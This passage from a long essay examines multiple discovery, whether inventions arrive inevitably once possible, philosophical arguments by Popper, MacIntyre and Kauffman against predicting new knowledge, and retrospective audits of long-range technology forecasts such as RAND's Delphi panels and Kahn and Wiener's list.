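The share of multiples hardly varied between chemical, mechanical, electrical and medical inventions, or between 1800 and 1970. Potter concluded that the ideas behind inventions are often fairly obvious to people at the time. Once people understood electricity, many thought of using it to send signals, drive machines and make light. Other inventions met a need that everyone in a trade knew about. Miners' lamps caused explosions, so several people designed safer ones. More than 30 people in England and Scotland tried to build a mechanical reaper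 between 1786 and 1831.

Potter's main explanation for why the rate is 38% for these inventions but only 2–3% for scientific papers is importance, and there is good evidence that it matters. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before they began, such as how many papers others had already written about the protein. Structures near the top of the range were 60% more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom. This supports Potter's explanation, but a 60% increase would only raise a rate of 3% to about 5%. Importance can explain most of the gap only if historic inventions are far more attractive than even a very promising protein, which they may well be. Clancy mentions that the busiest group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the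 median group.

Another reason for the gap is that Potter allowed much more time between discoveries. Hill and Stein counted rivals who finished within months of each other, whereas Potter counted failed reapers and light bulbs made decades before the successful ones. At a rediscovery rate of 2.5% a year, a discovery that nobody heard about would have a 40% chance of being made again within 20 years. That is close to Potter's 38%, even without adjusting for importance. The match is a coincidence, since Potter did not use a 20-year limit, but much of the conflict between the two figures disappears when they cover the same length of time.

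Potter also used a looser standard of similarity. His list counts the steam turbines of de Laval and Parsons as one invention, while a structural biologist would count two things that different as two proteins. Historians search much harder for forerunners of the light bulb than for those of a minor improvement to a valve. Potter would have liked to check less prominent inventions, but he thought hardly anyone had recorded who else attempted them.

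### If the discoverer had given up

Clancy turns the chance of losing a race into a rediscovery rate by supposing that a project takes a year and that the risk of somebody else publishing it stays at 2–3% in every later year. The chance that nobody has made the discovery after 20 years is then:

- at 2% a year: 0.98²⁰ = 67%
- at 3% a year: 0.97²⁰ = 54%
- at 10% a year: 0.90²⁰ = 12%

The first two lines are his estimate for a typical paper, and the third is an illustration for an important one. If a project takes two years instead of one, the same 2–3% risk is spread over twice the time, and the chance that a typical discovery is still unmade after 20 years rises to 74–82%.

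For protein structures, the correction should go the other way. Hill and Stein's 2.9% is the risk during the few months between deposit and publication. If that period averages four months, the yearly rate is about 8%, and only 17% of structures would still be unknown after 20 years. Proteins are a special case, because every specialist can see which ones still lack a structure. But Clancy's figures for a typical paper probably overstate how much the solutions to well-defined problems depend on whoever happens to find them.

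Clancy concludes that the main ideas in science and technology would have been found even if their discoverers had given up, but that lesser ideas might not have been. He worries most about discoveries whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect. Few people work on a question when nobody can see beforehand that it matters, so if one of them gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else makes the discovery.

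Potter doubts that they are so fragile. His list includes both inventions whose value was clear at the time, such as the miner's safety lamp, and discoveries whose value emerged later, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiples is still high. He admits that this is weak evidence because he did not compare the two groups. Nor can any such list include discoveries that everybody missed for lack of interest.

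The cases of X-rays and heredity suggest that each of them is partly right. Nobody was looking for X-rays, but many people could have discovered them if Röntgen had not, whereas few people besides Mendel had any reason to spend years growing and counting peas. A discovery of unrecognized importance can still have many potential discoverers if many people are doing the necessary work for some other reason.

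### When scientists could not read each other

Clancy's calculation could be tested by dividing the world's scientists into two groups that cannot communicate with each other and seeing whether both make the same discoveries. Wars have separated scientists in a similar but less complete way.

Before 1914, scientists in the countries that would soon be at war read the same journals and went to the same conferences. Once the fighting began, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018), whose work Clancy describes, used paper titles to study how research changed. They translated the titles into English, reduced the words to their roots and measured how closely each paper resembled the five most similar papers from its own side and the five most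 similar from the enemy's. Before the war, American papers were about as similar to German and Austrian papers as to other American ones. During the war, papers resembled the enemy's less each year, relative to those from their own side. This decline stopped when journals began to circulate again, but the two sides did not fully converge.

Two groups of scientists that had shared everything until 1914 began to work on different topics almost immediately afterwards. If existing knowledge determined what scientists do next, their topics should have stayed similar for a while. But two groups can work on different topics for four years and still eventually make the same discoveries. Armies also needed research, and they may not all have needed the same kind.

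The Cold War lasted much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) studied what happened to American mathematicians when the Soviet Union collapsed and their Soviet colleagues could publish and travel freely. The Soviets had developed whole areas of mathematics that Americans had barely studied. Andrei Kolmogorov had trained several generations of students in Moscow, including Vladimir Arnold, who founded symplectic topology. Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had already done much work on problems of that kind. After the collapse, Americans cited Soviet papers much more often.

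These examples show that a discovery can be within reach of capable people for decades without any of them making it. How often this happened is less certain. Suppose the two groups had been completely cut off from each other for 40 years, with Soviet results appearing at a steady pace. If Americans had a 2–3% chance of rediscovering each result in a given year, they would have missed 58–69% of them by the end. If the chance was 10%, they would have missed 23%. Borjas and Doran's evidence does not show which rate is closer to the truth. Neither the total number of mathematics papers nor the number of citations to them changed much after the Soviet collapse, which is surprising if Americans had been missing more than half of what the Soviets knew. Perhaps the most important results had crossed the border anyway, or Americans had found them independently. Clancy suggests checking how many of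 the 100 most cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West had an American equivalent, which would be a better test than any of the studies so far.

### Estimating the discoveries that nobody made

All these studies begin with discoveries that somebody made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a way to estimate how many others were ready to be made but were not. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men reaching into a tree with 1,000 apples on it. Some apples would have one hand on them and some two or three, but more than a third would have none. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed the idea into a theory of multiples.

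The mathematics is that of the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many independent opportunities for it and each has a small chance. Let *μ* be the average number of times that people make a given ripe discovery. The chance that they make it exactly *k* times is:

P(*k*) = *μ*ᵏ × exp(−*μ*) ÷ *k*!

Nobody can observe *μ* directly, because that would require counting the discoveries with no discoverer. But dividing the formula for three discoverers by the formula for two leaves *μ* ÷ 3, and both of those groups can be counted. In 1961 Merton reported on 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. So *μ* ÷ 3 = 51 ÷ 179, which makes *μ* about 0.85. Putting this back into the formula gives the shares of all ripe discoveries:

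- never made: exp(−0.85) = 43%
- made once: 0.85 × 43% = 36%
- made more than once: the remaining 21%

By this estimate, more than a third of the discoveries that people did make were multiples. That is close to Potter's share for famous inventions and far above the rate for ordinary papers, which makes sense because Merton's examples were mostly well known.

The doublets and triplets cannot test the model because they determined *μ*, but the larger multiples can. The model predicts 11 quadruplets and Merton had 17, a difference that could be due to chance. It fails badly on discoveries with five or more discoverers, where it predicts two and Merton had another 17, including two with nine claimants each.

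There would be too many large multiples if some discoveries attracted far more people than others. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 1,800 minor discoveries with an average of 0.5 discoverers each and 155 major ones with an average of 2.

| Times made | Merton's count | Model with one average (0.85) | Model with minor and major discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | unknown | 490 | 1,113 |
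| Once | unknown | 419 | 588 |
| Twice | 179 | 179 | 178 |
| Three times | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Four times | 17 | 11 | 17 |
| Five or more | 17 | 2 | 8 |

The second model fits the counts better. It raises the share of ripe discoveries that nobody made from 43% to 57% and lowers the share made more than once from 21% to 13%. In this model, 59% of major discoveries are multiples, compared with only 9% of minor ones. Other mixtures would give other figures. Simonton ran into the same difficulty in 1986, when he simulated six versions of the theory, some of which allowed scientists to hear of one another's successes and failures. The versions produced similar proportions of doublets, triplets and larger multiples, but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. The figure of 43% is therefore the least trustworthy result of the calculation, although it bears most directly on inevitability.

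Even a perfect fit would not have shown whether discoveries are inevitable or lucky, because the formula contains only the average. An average of 0.85 could come from 1,000 people who each have a chance of 0.00085 or from 100 people who each have a chance of 0.0085. A few exceptional scientists could also be much more likely to succeed than everyone else, and the counts would look nearly the same as long as each person's chance was small. Someone who shares Ogburn's view can say that the state of knowledge sets the average and luck decides only who makes each discovery, while someone who believes in luck can say that the average merely records how many accidents there were. Both would expect about 51 triplets for every 179 doublets. Telling these views apart would require checking whether the average jumps when a missing tool or piece of knowledge arrives, which Merton's list can't show because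 it mixes discoveries from different centuries and fields.

Merton asked, in connection with research funding, how many scientists have to work on a problem before someone is very likely to solve it, and the model gives a rough answer. Doubling the number of people, and with it the average, would cut the share of discoveries left unmade from 43% to 18%. Cutting it to 5% would take an average of 3, at which point 80% of discoveries would be multiples. Discoveries that are nearly certain to arrive on time should therefore nearly always have several discoverers, unless news of the first discovery stops the others. Outside a few famous problems, the rates of multiples that researchers have measured are far lower.

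## If an invention is bound to come, can it be known in advance?

Ogburn and Thomas held that inventions come once their preconditions are in place. If so, an invention should rarely appear long after it becomes possible, and someone who tracked the preconditions could predict roughly when it would appear. Brian Potter estimated the wait in *How long do we wait for new inventions?* (May 2026), which covers 190 inventions from before 1970. He had Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic language model, estimate how much earlier people could have built each one, and it gave dates for 166 of them. About 90% appeared within 50 years of becoming "straightforward" to build. Of those invented after 1900, 75% appeared within 10 years.

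If every invention had the same chance of appearing in each year after that date, 75% in ten years would mean a chance of about 13% a year, and half the inventions would appear within five years. A lag that short would help a forecaster, but anyone who noticed a dangerous invention only when it became straightforward to build would usually have less than a decade to prepare.

### When does an invention become possible?

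An invention can be barely possible long before it is straightforward. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed one of Babbage's calculating machines, a difference engine, from his drawings, with parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could have made. The difference engine is much simpler than the analytical engine, but its completion suggests that money and management held Babbage back at least as much as the limits of metalworking did.

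The date also depends on what counts as a precondition and what counts as part of the invention. By 1886 petrol engines were driving vehicles, and in the early 1890s Otto Lilienthal was making regular glider flights in Germany. A historian who thinks an airplane needed only wings and a light engine might therefore say it was ripe by about 1890, a lag of some 13 years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But the Wrights also had to learn how to control an aircraft, and they had no satisfactory method until their 1902 glider. The lag was about a year if knowing how to control an aircraft was a precondition, and still some 13 years if it was part of what they invented.

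The maser, which amplifies microwaves and led to the laser, is just as hard to date. It relies on stimulated emission, in which a passing wave makes an energized molecule emit a matching wave. Einstein published the principle in 1917, and Charles Townes and his colleagues at Columbia University had built a working maser by 1954. The lag is 37 years if counted from the theory, but only nine if counted from the end of the Second World War, when radar research had given physicists good microwave equipment and the skill to use it.

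The maser was also a multiple: Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the idea in Moscow, independently of Townes. Yet Townes later recalled that two of the most eminent physicists in his own department, Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, had told him it would not work and urged him to stop. They knew the theory and the equipment as well as almost anyone. Evidently, experts can expect an invention to fail even when several people are close to making it.

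### Inventions that came late

Some inventions seem to have come much later than they could have. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* lists the bicycle, the cotton gin, the threshing machine, wind power and semaphore signaling among those that have puzzled historians, and sensibly adds that a delay needs explaining only if it was abnormally long.

Semaphore is a good test because it required little technology. A chain of towers can pass messages across a country if each has movable arms on its roof and an operator with a telescope. Telescopes existed by 1608, and Robert Hooke described a signaling system of this kind to the Royal Society in 1684. The first long line, from Paris to Lille, opened in 1794, when France was at war and its government urgently wanted news from the front. For more than a century before that, the knowledge and equipment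 were available, but no customer was willing to pay for dozens of towers and their crews.

The bicycle is a less clear case. Karl von Drais rode a two-wheeler in 1817, pushing it along with his feet. Pedals did not become common until the 1860s, and the chain-driven bicycle with wheels of similar size came in 1885. Bad roads and expensive metal parts probably explain part of the delay, but it is hard to believe that nobody could have attached pedals to Drais's machine for over forty years. A forecaster in 1820 could reasonably have expected pedals within a decade, but would have been wrong.

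### How far hindsight helps

Claude knew when each invention had actually appeared. It had almost certainly read histories explaining why the inventions came when they did, and these tend to emphasize whatever appeared shortly beforehand. A historian who knows that the maser came in 1954 will look to wartime radar for an explanation, but might have looked to the 1920s if somebody had built one in 1930. The estimated dates may therefore be too close to the real ones. A fairer test would be to hide the outcome and ask which of many proposed inventions had become straightforward by a given date, including some that nobody built.

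Collecting inventions by the date they appeared also makes lags look shorter if the number of inventions becoming possible each year is growing. Suppose that number doubles every 20 years, and people build half of the inventions at once and the other half after 40 years. Then 80% of the inventions that appear in any year will have been built at once, compared with a true share of 50%, because the slow ones became possible when the yearly number was only a quarter as large. Potter's list also leaves out inventions that were possible before 1970 but appeared later or never.

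The 24 inventions without an estimate are a more serious problem for prediction. Most were scientific discoveries or accidents, the cases most likely to surprise a forecaster. Leaving them out makes sense, because the date when someone could have built an invention means little if nobody could have set out to build it. But if all 24 count as failures, the share that arrived within 50 years falls from 90% to 79%. Even that figure is generous, because a list of famous inventions up to 1970 may not represent later ones.

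Even knowing the lags exactly would help mainly with predicting the near future. To predict the airplane from the light engine, someone in 1890 needed only to know that such engines existed. Someone in 1840 would have had to predict the engine first, and before that the fuel and machining it required. If each of three steps has an uncertainty of ten years, and the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the final date is about 17 years. This calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows what the steps are, which some philosophers consider impossible.

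### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that people cannot predict the growth of knowledge. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief, which he attributed to Marx among others, that history follows laws from which a scientist can work out its future course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the five steps in Popper's preface, which amount to this:

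1. What people come to know has a strong effect on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So no such method can predict the course of history.
4. A theoretical science of history, on the model of theoretical physics, is therefore impossible.
5. Historicism aims at such a science, so it fails.

Nearly everything depends on the second step, which a commentary at Mises Wire also singles out. Popper thought this step convincing in itself, since nobody can know today what people will know only tomorrow. Read literally, that reason is true by definition, but it rules out only advance knowledge of what a discovery will contain. A doctor who says that a laboratory will identify the virus behind an outbreak within a month is predicting the growth of knowledge without knowing what the virus is.

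Popper also claimed to have a formal proof. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his conclusion that no predictor, human or machine, can predict "its own future results". Roughly, the argument is that a machine cannot predict today the result of a calculation it will finish next year. If it could, it would have the result today, so the result would not be new next year. If it has to do the whole calculation first, it gets the answer too late for a prediction. Popper extended the argument to whole societies of predictors that exchange information, and concluded that no society can predict its own future knowledge.

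McDonough traces the second step to Popper's belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, with no fixed laws that settle everything in advance. That belief may have made the conclusion attractive to Popper, but the argument about self-prediction does not depend on it and would apply even to a perfectly regular machine. Such limits also have independent support. David Wolpert showed in 2001 that no computer of any kind can completely predict a world it is part of, even one governed by strict laws, as *Economics for a creative world* (Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues, 2014) points out.

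The proof does not apply to an observer who already has the knowledge. In 1670, when Newton had the calculus and Leibniz did not, Newton could have predicted, with good reason, that another mathematician working on tangents and areas would soon find a similar method. He would have been predicting somebody else's results, not his own. The exception works best if the observer keeps the method private, because sharing it would change what there was to predict.

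McDonough notes that Popper allowed another exception. He did not reject all social prediction, and accepted that an economist could say what would happen under specified conditions. A forecaster could similarly say that if light engines are available and many people are trying to fly, someone will probably succeed within twenty years. Conditional predictions like this are most of what the theory of multiples requires, but the forecaster must still find out whether the conditions hold.

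McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not foresee how much farming would improve. His forecast did fail, but the failure also shows that a forecaster who leaves out future knowledge is still making a prediction about it. Malthus in effect predicted that farmers would learn too little to matter. He would have been closer to the truth if he had predicted that they would learn a good deal, and he could have done so without naming any technique.

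### MacIntyre and the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed another of Popper's arguments in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. By the time the first has explained the rim, spokes and hub, the wheel has been invented, and the prediction has nothing left to predict. The argument has three steps:

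1. To predict an invention, a person must say what it is.
2. If the invention consists of a radically new concept, saying what it is means working out that concept.
3. Working out the concept is making the invention, so nobody can predict it beforehand.

MacIntyre anticipated the reply that Jules Verne had predicted flying machines. He wrote that anyone who knew about birds and machines could put the two ideas together, so a flying machine was new but not *radically* new. He also wanted predictions to have rational grounds, and denied that Verne's did.

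This reply protects the argument but greatly reduces its scope. Many of the listed inventions, such as the steamboat, combine things people already had, so MacIntyre's argument does not apply to them. He gave no test for when a concept is radically new. Even the wheel might not qualify, since people who moved heavy stones on logs already had something that rolled.

The third step is also doubtful for anything that has to work. The Stone Age speaker has invented the idea of a wheel but has not made one, and might still correctly predict that somebody would within ten years. Hooke described semaphore 110 years before the line to Lille, and Lilienfeld patented a transistor long before anyone had a working one. In both cases, forecasters had the concept for decades and could have asked how long it would take to make it work. The argument is stronger for theories, because once somebody has fully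 stated a theory, there may be nothing left to build.

Another of MacIntyre's examples suggests how to predict an invention without describing it. He imagined a chess player who knows that he and his twin brother always make the same move in the same position. If the player learns that his brother faced his current position yesterday, he can predict that he will make "the same move as my brother", but not whether he will move the knight or the bishop. MacIntyre used this to argue that people who are still deciding what to do cannot predict their choice in terms of the options they are considering. Similarly, someone who had never thought of a wheel could predict that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, because the need was obvious and many people had reason to work on it. This is still a prediction about the wheel, though it is much less useful than a description of one because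 it identifies only the goal and not the means.

MacIntyre also argued from mathematical logic. He imagined a program that could name some statements mathematicians had not yet proved but would prove within ten years. In the 1930s Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can decide, for every statement in a rich enough system, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre concluded that nobody could write the program, and that the future of mathematics was unpredictable as a matter of logic.

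This doesn't follow, because Church's result is about a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement, whereas MacIntyre's program had to name only some. A simple program could pick two 50-digit numbers that nobody had ever multiplied, state their product and correctly predict that a mathematician with a computer would prove it that afternoon. Such predictions are worthless but possible, so logic alone does not rule out more interesting ones. How well anyone can predict which famous conjectures will be settled is an empirical question. MacIntyre admitted that his premise was controversial and that he had not strictly proved that people could never make such predictions.

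He accepted that historians can explain discoveries afterwards, and that for some kinds of discovery they can explain why certain periods had more than others, citing Price's work among the evidence. If the number of discoveries depends on things forecasters can measure in advance, such as the number of researchers, they may be able to estimate how many discoveries the next decade will bring without knowing what any of them will be.

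### Kauffman and the uses of a screwdriver

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues argue, more radically, that people can't even list the possibilities. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) begins with how physicists make predictions. A physicist first defines a system's phase space, which is the set of all states it could be in. For balls on a billiard table, the phase space consists of all the positions and speeds they could have. Laws of motion then determine how the balls get from one state to another, but these laws can't be applied without the phase space.

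Longo and colleagues argue that evolution has no fixed phase space, or set of possible states, because organisms keep finding new functions for old parts. Their main example is the swim bladder, which keeps a fish at a chosen depth and which they say evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, and a sac containing both air and water turned out to help control buoyancy. A biologist who knew everything about lungs as breathing organs would not have known to track buoyancy. The swim bladder in turn made it possible for a worm or bacterium to evolve to live in it. Kauffman calls the things that are one step away from what exists the "adjacent possible". Longo and colleagues conclude that "we do not even know what 'can' happen".

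Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, apply the argument to tools, and extend it to technology in general. A screwdriver can drive screws, open a can of paint, wedge a door shut or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. They make three claims about such uses:

- The number of uses is indefinite. It is not 17 or 213, and nobody could show that it is infinite. New uses also appear as the world changes, since nobody in 1265 could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit a wire.
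- The uses have no natural order, so there is no rule for getting from one to the next.
- Nobody can deduce one use from another. That an engine block makes a good paperweight does not imply that its corners can crack coconuts.

If nobody can list all the uses, they say, the uses do not form a set in the mathematical sense, because mathematicians identify a set by its members. Without sets there are no numbers or equations for predicting new uses. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) argues similarly that nobody could have specified the market for tractors before tractors existed and people had tried them.

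Koppl and colleagues apply the argument to economics and distinguish the problem from ordinary chaos. In some simple equations, an error in the 16th decimal place grows so fast that the forecast is useless after 50 steps. Weather forecasters have this kind of problem, but they at least know that next month will bring some combination of temperature, wind and rain. An economist forecasting the next century does not even know which goods will exist to be priced. Koppl and colleagues write that the Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of computing, eventually led to the Web and the iPad, and that nobody could have specified either in Turing's time.

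That example is too strong. In 1945, nine years before Turing died, the American engineer Vannevar Bush described a desk with screens on which a person could call up documents and follow links between them. Bush wrongly expected it to use microfilm and did not foresee the network, but he predicted much of what people would use the Web for by asking what researchers needed.

The logical argument also proves less than Kauffman and Roli claim. Nobody can complete the list of uses for a screwdriver, but they named about ten in a paragraph, and a patient group could probably name several hundred. An incomplete list may include nearly all the uses that matter for some purpose. The argument shows that a forecaster can never be certain of perfect recall, that is, of having listed every use, but it doesn't show that recall must be low.

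Kauffman and Roli consider the objection that a detailed enough description would contain every possibility. Every device is an arrangement of atoms, for instance, and physicists know in principle what arrangements there are. Kauffman and Roli reply that such a description omits what the arrangements are *for*. They compare it to Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible 410-page book, where only a reader who understands the good books can tell them from gibberish. This answer is convincing. There are also too many arrangements to check one by one. About 10²⁶⁰ different proteins 200 units long are possible. If each of the 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe had made one every 10⁻⁴³ seconds (the shortest possible moment) since the universe began 10¹⁷ seconds ago, they would have made 10¹⁴⁰. Making them all would therefore take 10¹²⁰ times the age of the universe. (Kauffman and Roli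 give 10³⁷, but their own figures lead to the larger number.) Still, chess has a comparable number of possible games, and good players predict one another's moves without listing them.

Kauffman's theory has also been criticized on philosophical grounds. *Stuart Kauffman's metaphysics of the adjacent possible*, a peer-reviewed critique, argues that the theory commits him to controversial beliefs, including that possibilities are in some sense real and that wholes can act on their parts. Forecasters can ignore this dispute, because listing uses is difficult in practice whether or not possibilities are real.

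### Counting what nobody can name

Statisticians have ways to estimate how many new things will appear without listing them. One comes from Turing's own wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If *N* is the number of observations so far and *n*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then:

chance that the next observation is a new kind ≈ *n*₁ ÷ *N*

Suppose an observer watches people use screwdrivers 1,000 times and sees 20 kinds of use only once each. The chance that the next use will be a new kind is about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. This method works only while the world stays much the same, so it would have failed when electric wiring arrived.

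*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes a model of a changing world, based on Kauffman's adjacent possible. The model is an urn of colored balls, in which drawing a color for the first time counts as a novelty. After each draw, the experimenter returns the ball with *ρ* extra balls of the same color, because people tend to repeat what they have done. If the color is new, the experimenter also adds *ν* + 1 balls of colors not yet in the urn, because each novelty makes others possible. When *ν* is smaller than *ρ*, the number of different colors seen after *n* draws grows roughly as *n* raised to the power *ν*/*ρ*. If *ν* is half of *ρ*, four times as many draws produce twice as many novelties.

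The model gives the rate at which novelties appear without identifying them, so their pace can be predictable even if nobody can list them in advance. But these novelties include hearing a song or using a word for the first time, which happen far more often than inventions and usually matter less. A count also doesn't distinguish between novelties, so knowing to expect 40 important inventions in a decade would not help a defender decide which one to prepare for.

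Koppl and colleagues accept that regularities remain. They expect the variety of goods to keep growing, and cite an estimate that the Yanomami people of the Amazon have about 300 kinds of goods while New York City has about 10 billion. They also accept laws in an "if-then" form, much as Popper did. But they deny that a forecaster could derive the particular goods to come from a set of equations.

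### The case for convergence

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that technology develops in a largely inevitable sequence. His evidence includes multiples and convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar organs. He reasoned that neither should be common if chance and endless possibility ruled. Kelly did not think that every detail was inevitable. Many people have the same general idea, such as the inevitable one of electric light, but fewer work out a particular version, and a finished product such as Edison's bulb may be unique in its materials and design.

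Longo and colleagues themselves mention the best biological example. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved strikingly similar camera-like eyes, so they say that evolution is not simply random. Optics explains much of the similarity, because there are only a few ways to form an image, such as a small hole, a lens or a curved mirror. A physicist who had never seen an eye, but knew that animals benefit from seeing, could have predicted most of the designs. The physicist would start from that need and work out how physics allows an animal to meet it, without having to list everything a patch of light-sensitive cells might be good for.

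As with the steam turbine, the general claim is easier to defend than the particular one but less useful to a forecaster. Kelly also chose his examples in hindsight, when it is easy to describe two inventions at whatever level of detail makes them look the same. But multiple discoveries support him better than that criticism suggests, because in cases like calculus and protein structures the discoverers' results matched in much of their detail.

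Rocketry shows how much detail a forecaster can get from physics when the goal is clear. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometers per second, including losses to gravity and air. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, as Tsiolkovsky proposed, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometers per second. By the rocket equation, the starting mass must then be about 8.5 times the final mass, so fuel has to make up 88% of a single-stage rocket at launch. Tsiolkovsky's prediction of both the capability and its mechanism was rationally grounded, and he made it 54 years before the first satellite and 60 years before a hydrogen-fueled rocket stage flew successfully. MacIntyre could reply that a space rocket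 was not a radically new concept, since fireworks already existed, but by that standard neither were many of the weapons that people have had to prepare against. Tsiolkovsky could not use the equation to predict when a rocket would reach orbit or what people would use satellites for.

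## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Only a few researchers have taken whole collections of technology forecasts that looked more than a decade ahead and checked every one. They report success rates from 14% to 76%. This is a fairer test than citing famous forecasts, which can support either side of the argument about whether technology is predictable. Tsiolkovsky was right about hydrogen-fueled rockets sixty years ahead of time, while Comte declared the chemistry of the stars unknowable a few decades before astronomers worked it out. Muehlhauser complained in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that most of the debate consists of such examples.

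### RAND's experts and the 30% rule

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one of the first large surveys of experts about future technology. They used RAND's Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The method is meant to pool their knowledge without letting the most senior or talkative experts dominate. The panels estimated dates for developments such as reliable weather forecasts (1972 to 1988) and a central data store with wide access (1971 to 1991).

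Half a century later, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid an engineering firm to check these forecasts and those in 15 other documents. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close enough to the predicted date. The gap could be at most 30% of the time between making the forecast and the predicted date, so something predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If the forecasters gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. By these rules, 11 of the 61 RAND forecasts that Mullins could check (18%) succeeded.

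Of the 58 expert forecasts that Mullins kept after removing outliers, nearly all of them from RAND, 19 had come true. On average, these came true six years earlier than predicted, which is not the error people usually expect of futurists. The average makes the experts look more cautious than they were, because it leaves out predictions that still have not come true. A few of the forecasts also seem to describe things that already existed. For example, the panel expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. Even so, people preparing against a weapon would have more to fear from an early arrival than a late one, and an average error of six years is a large part of the time they would have had to prepare.

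Of the 128 technology forecasts in the 16 documents, 47 (37%) succeeded. Mullins compared the success rates with that of a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time if horizons ran from 1 to 36 years and events could fall anywhere in a 59-year period. (The 30% rule allows an average window of about 12 years, roughly a fifth of 59.) Muehlhauser did not find this comparison convincing. It assumes that every event happens eventually, which makes guessing look too easy for something like human hibernation. It also does not account for how obvious some events were in advance.

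The 37% success rate depends heavily on two NASA documents from the 1970s, in which 34 of 65 forecasts succeeded. If all 65 count as technology forecasts, 13 of the other 63 succeeded, or 21%, the same as guessing. NASA had an advantage because it could make some of its forecasts come true. For example, one forecast from 1975 was that a satellite relay system, which NASA was planning, would handle data at gigabit rates by 2000.

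Mullins also compared methods across all subjects, including population and the economy. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, and expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time. However, half of the 80 trend forecasts came from a single United Nations study of urban and rural population, and 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from RAND. The comparison is therefore largely between forecasting population and dating future inventions, which is much harder, so it is weak evidence that trends are more reliable than experts. Mullins reported that every method beat guessing, but the experts did slightly worse than guessing. The statistical test failed to show that they were worse, which is not evidence that they were better.

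### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with scientific backgrounds to judge the list. They rated each forecast 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?") (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

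The best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to the home and many applications for lasers. The worst included human hibernation, cheap and reasonably effective missile defense, and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power. The low rating for nuclear explosives is debatable, because the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as digging reservoirs and putting out gas fires. The capability existed, but people decided it was not worth having, so a forecaster could have understood the technology well and still misjudged the demand for it.

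Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. The book's second list is evidence against a more charitable reading that Muehlhauser considered, in which they agreed only that each innovation was fairly likely. That list contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. This allows probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were even more likely. With probabilities of at least 83% each, they should have expected at least 83 successes instead of 45.

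Someone who used the list to prepare for the future would have prepared for more wrong things than right ones. For severe dangers, that would still be an excellent result. The overconfidence is more harmful, because it would have discouraged people from preparing for anything not on the list.

### How 14% and 76% can both be right

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, including Mullins, found the lowest success rate. Using the same 30% rule, they counted about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead as successful, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts.

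The highest accuracy score comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), two senior figures at the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they collected forecasts made between 1991 and 2000 about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Their five sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They dropped vague statements and merged similar ones, which left 81 forecasts, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided". Ten Army scientists then judged whether each technology would exist by 2020, giving partial credit for forecasts that were partly right. The average score was 0.76.

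| Forecasts | Scored by | What counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
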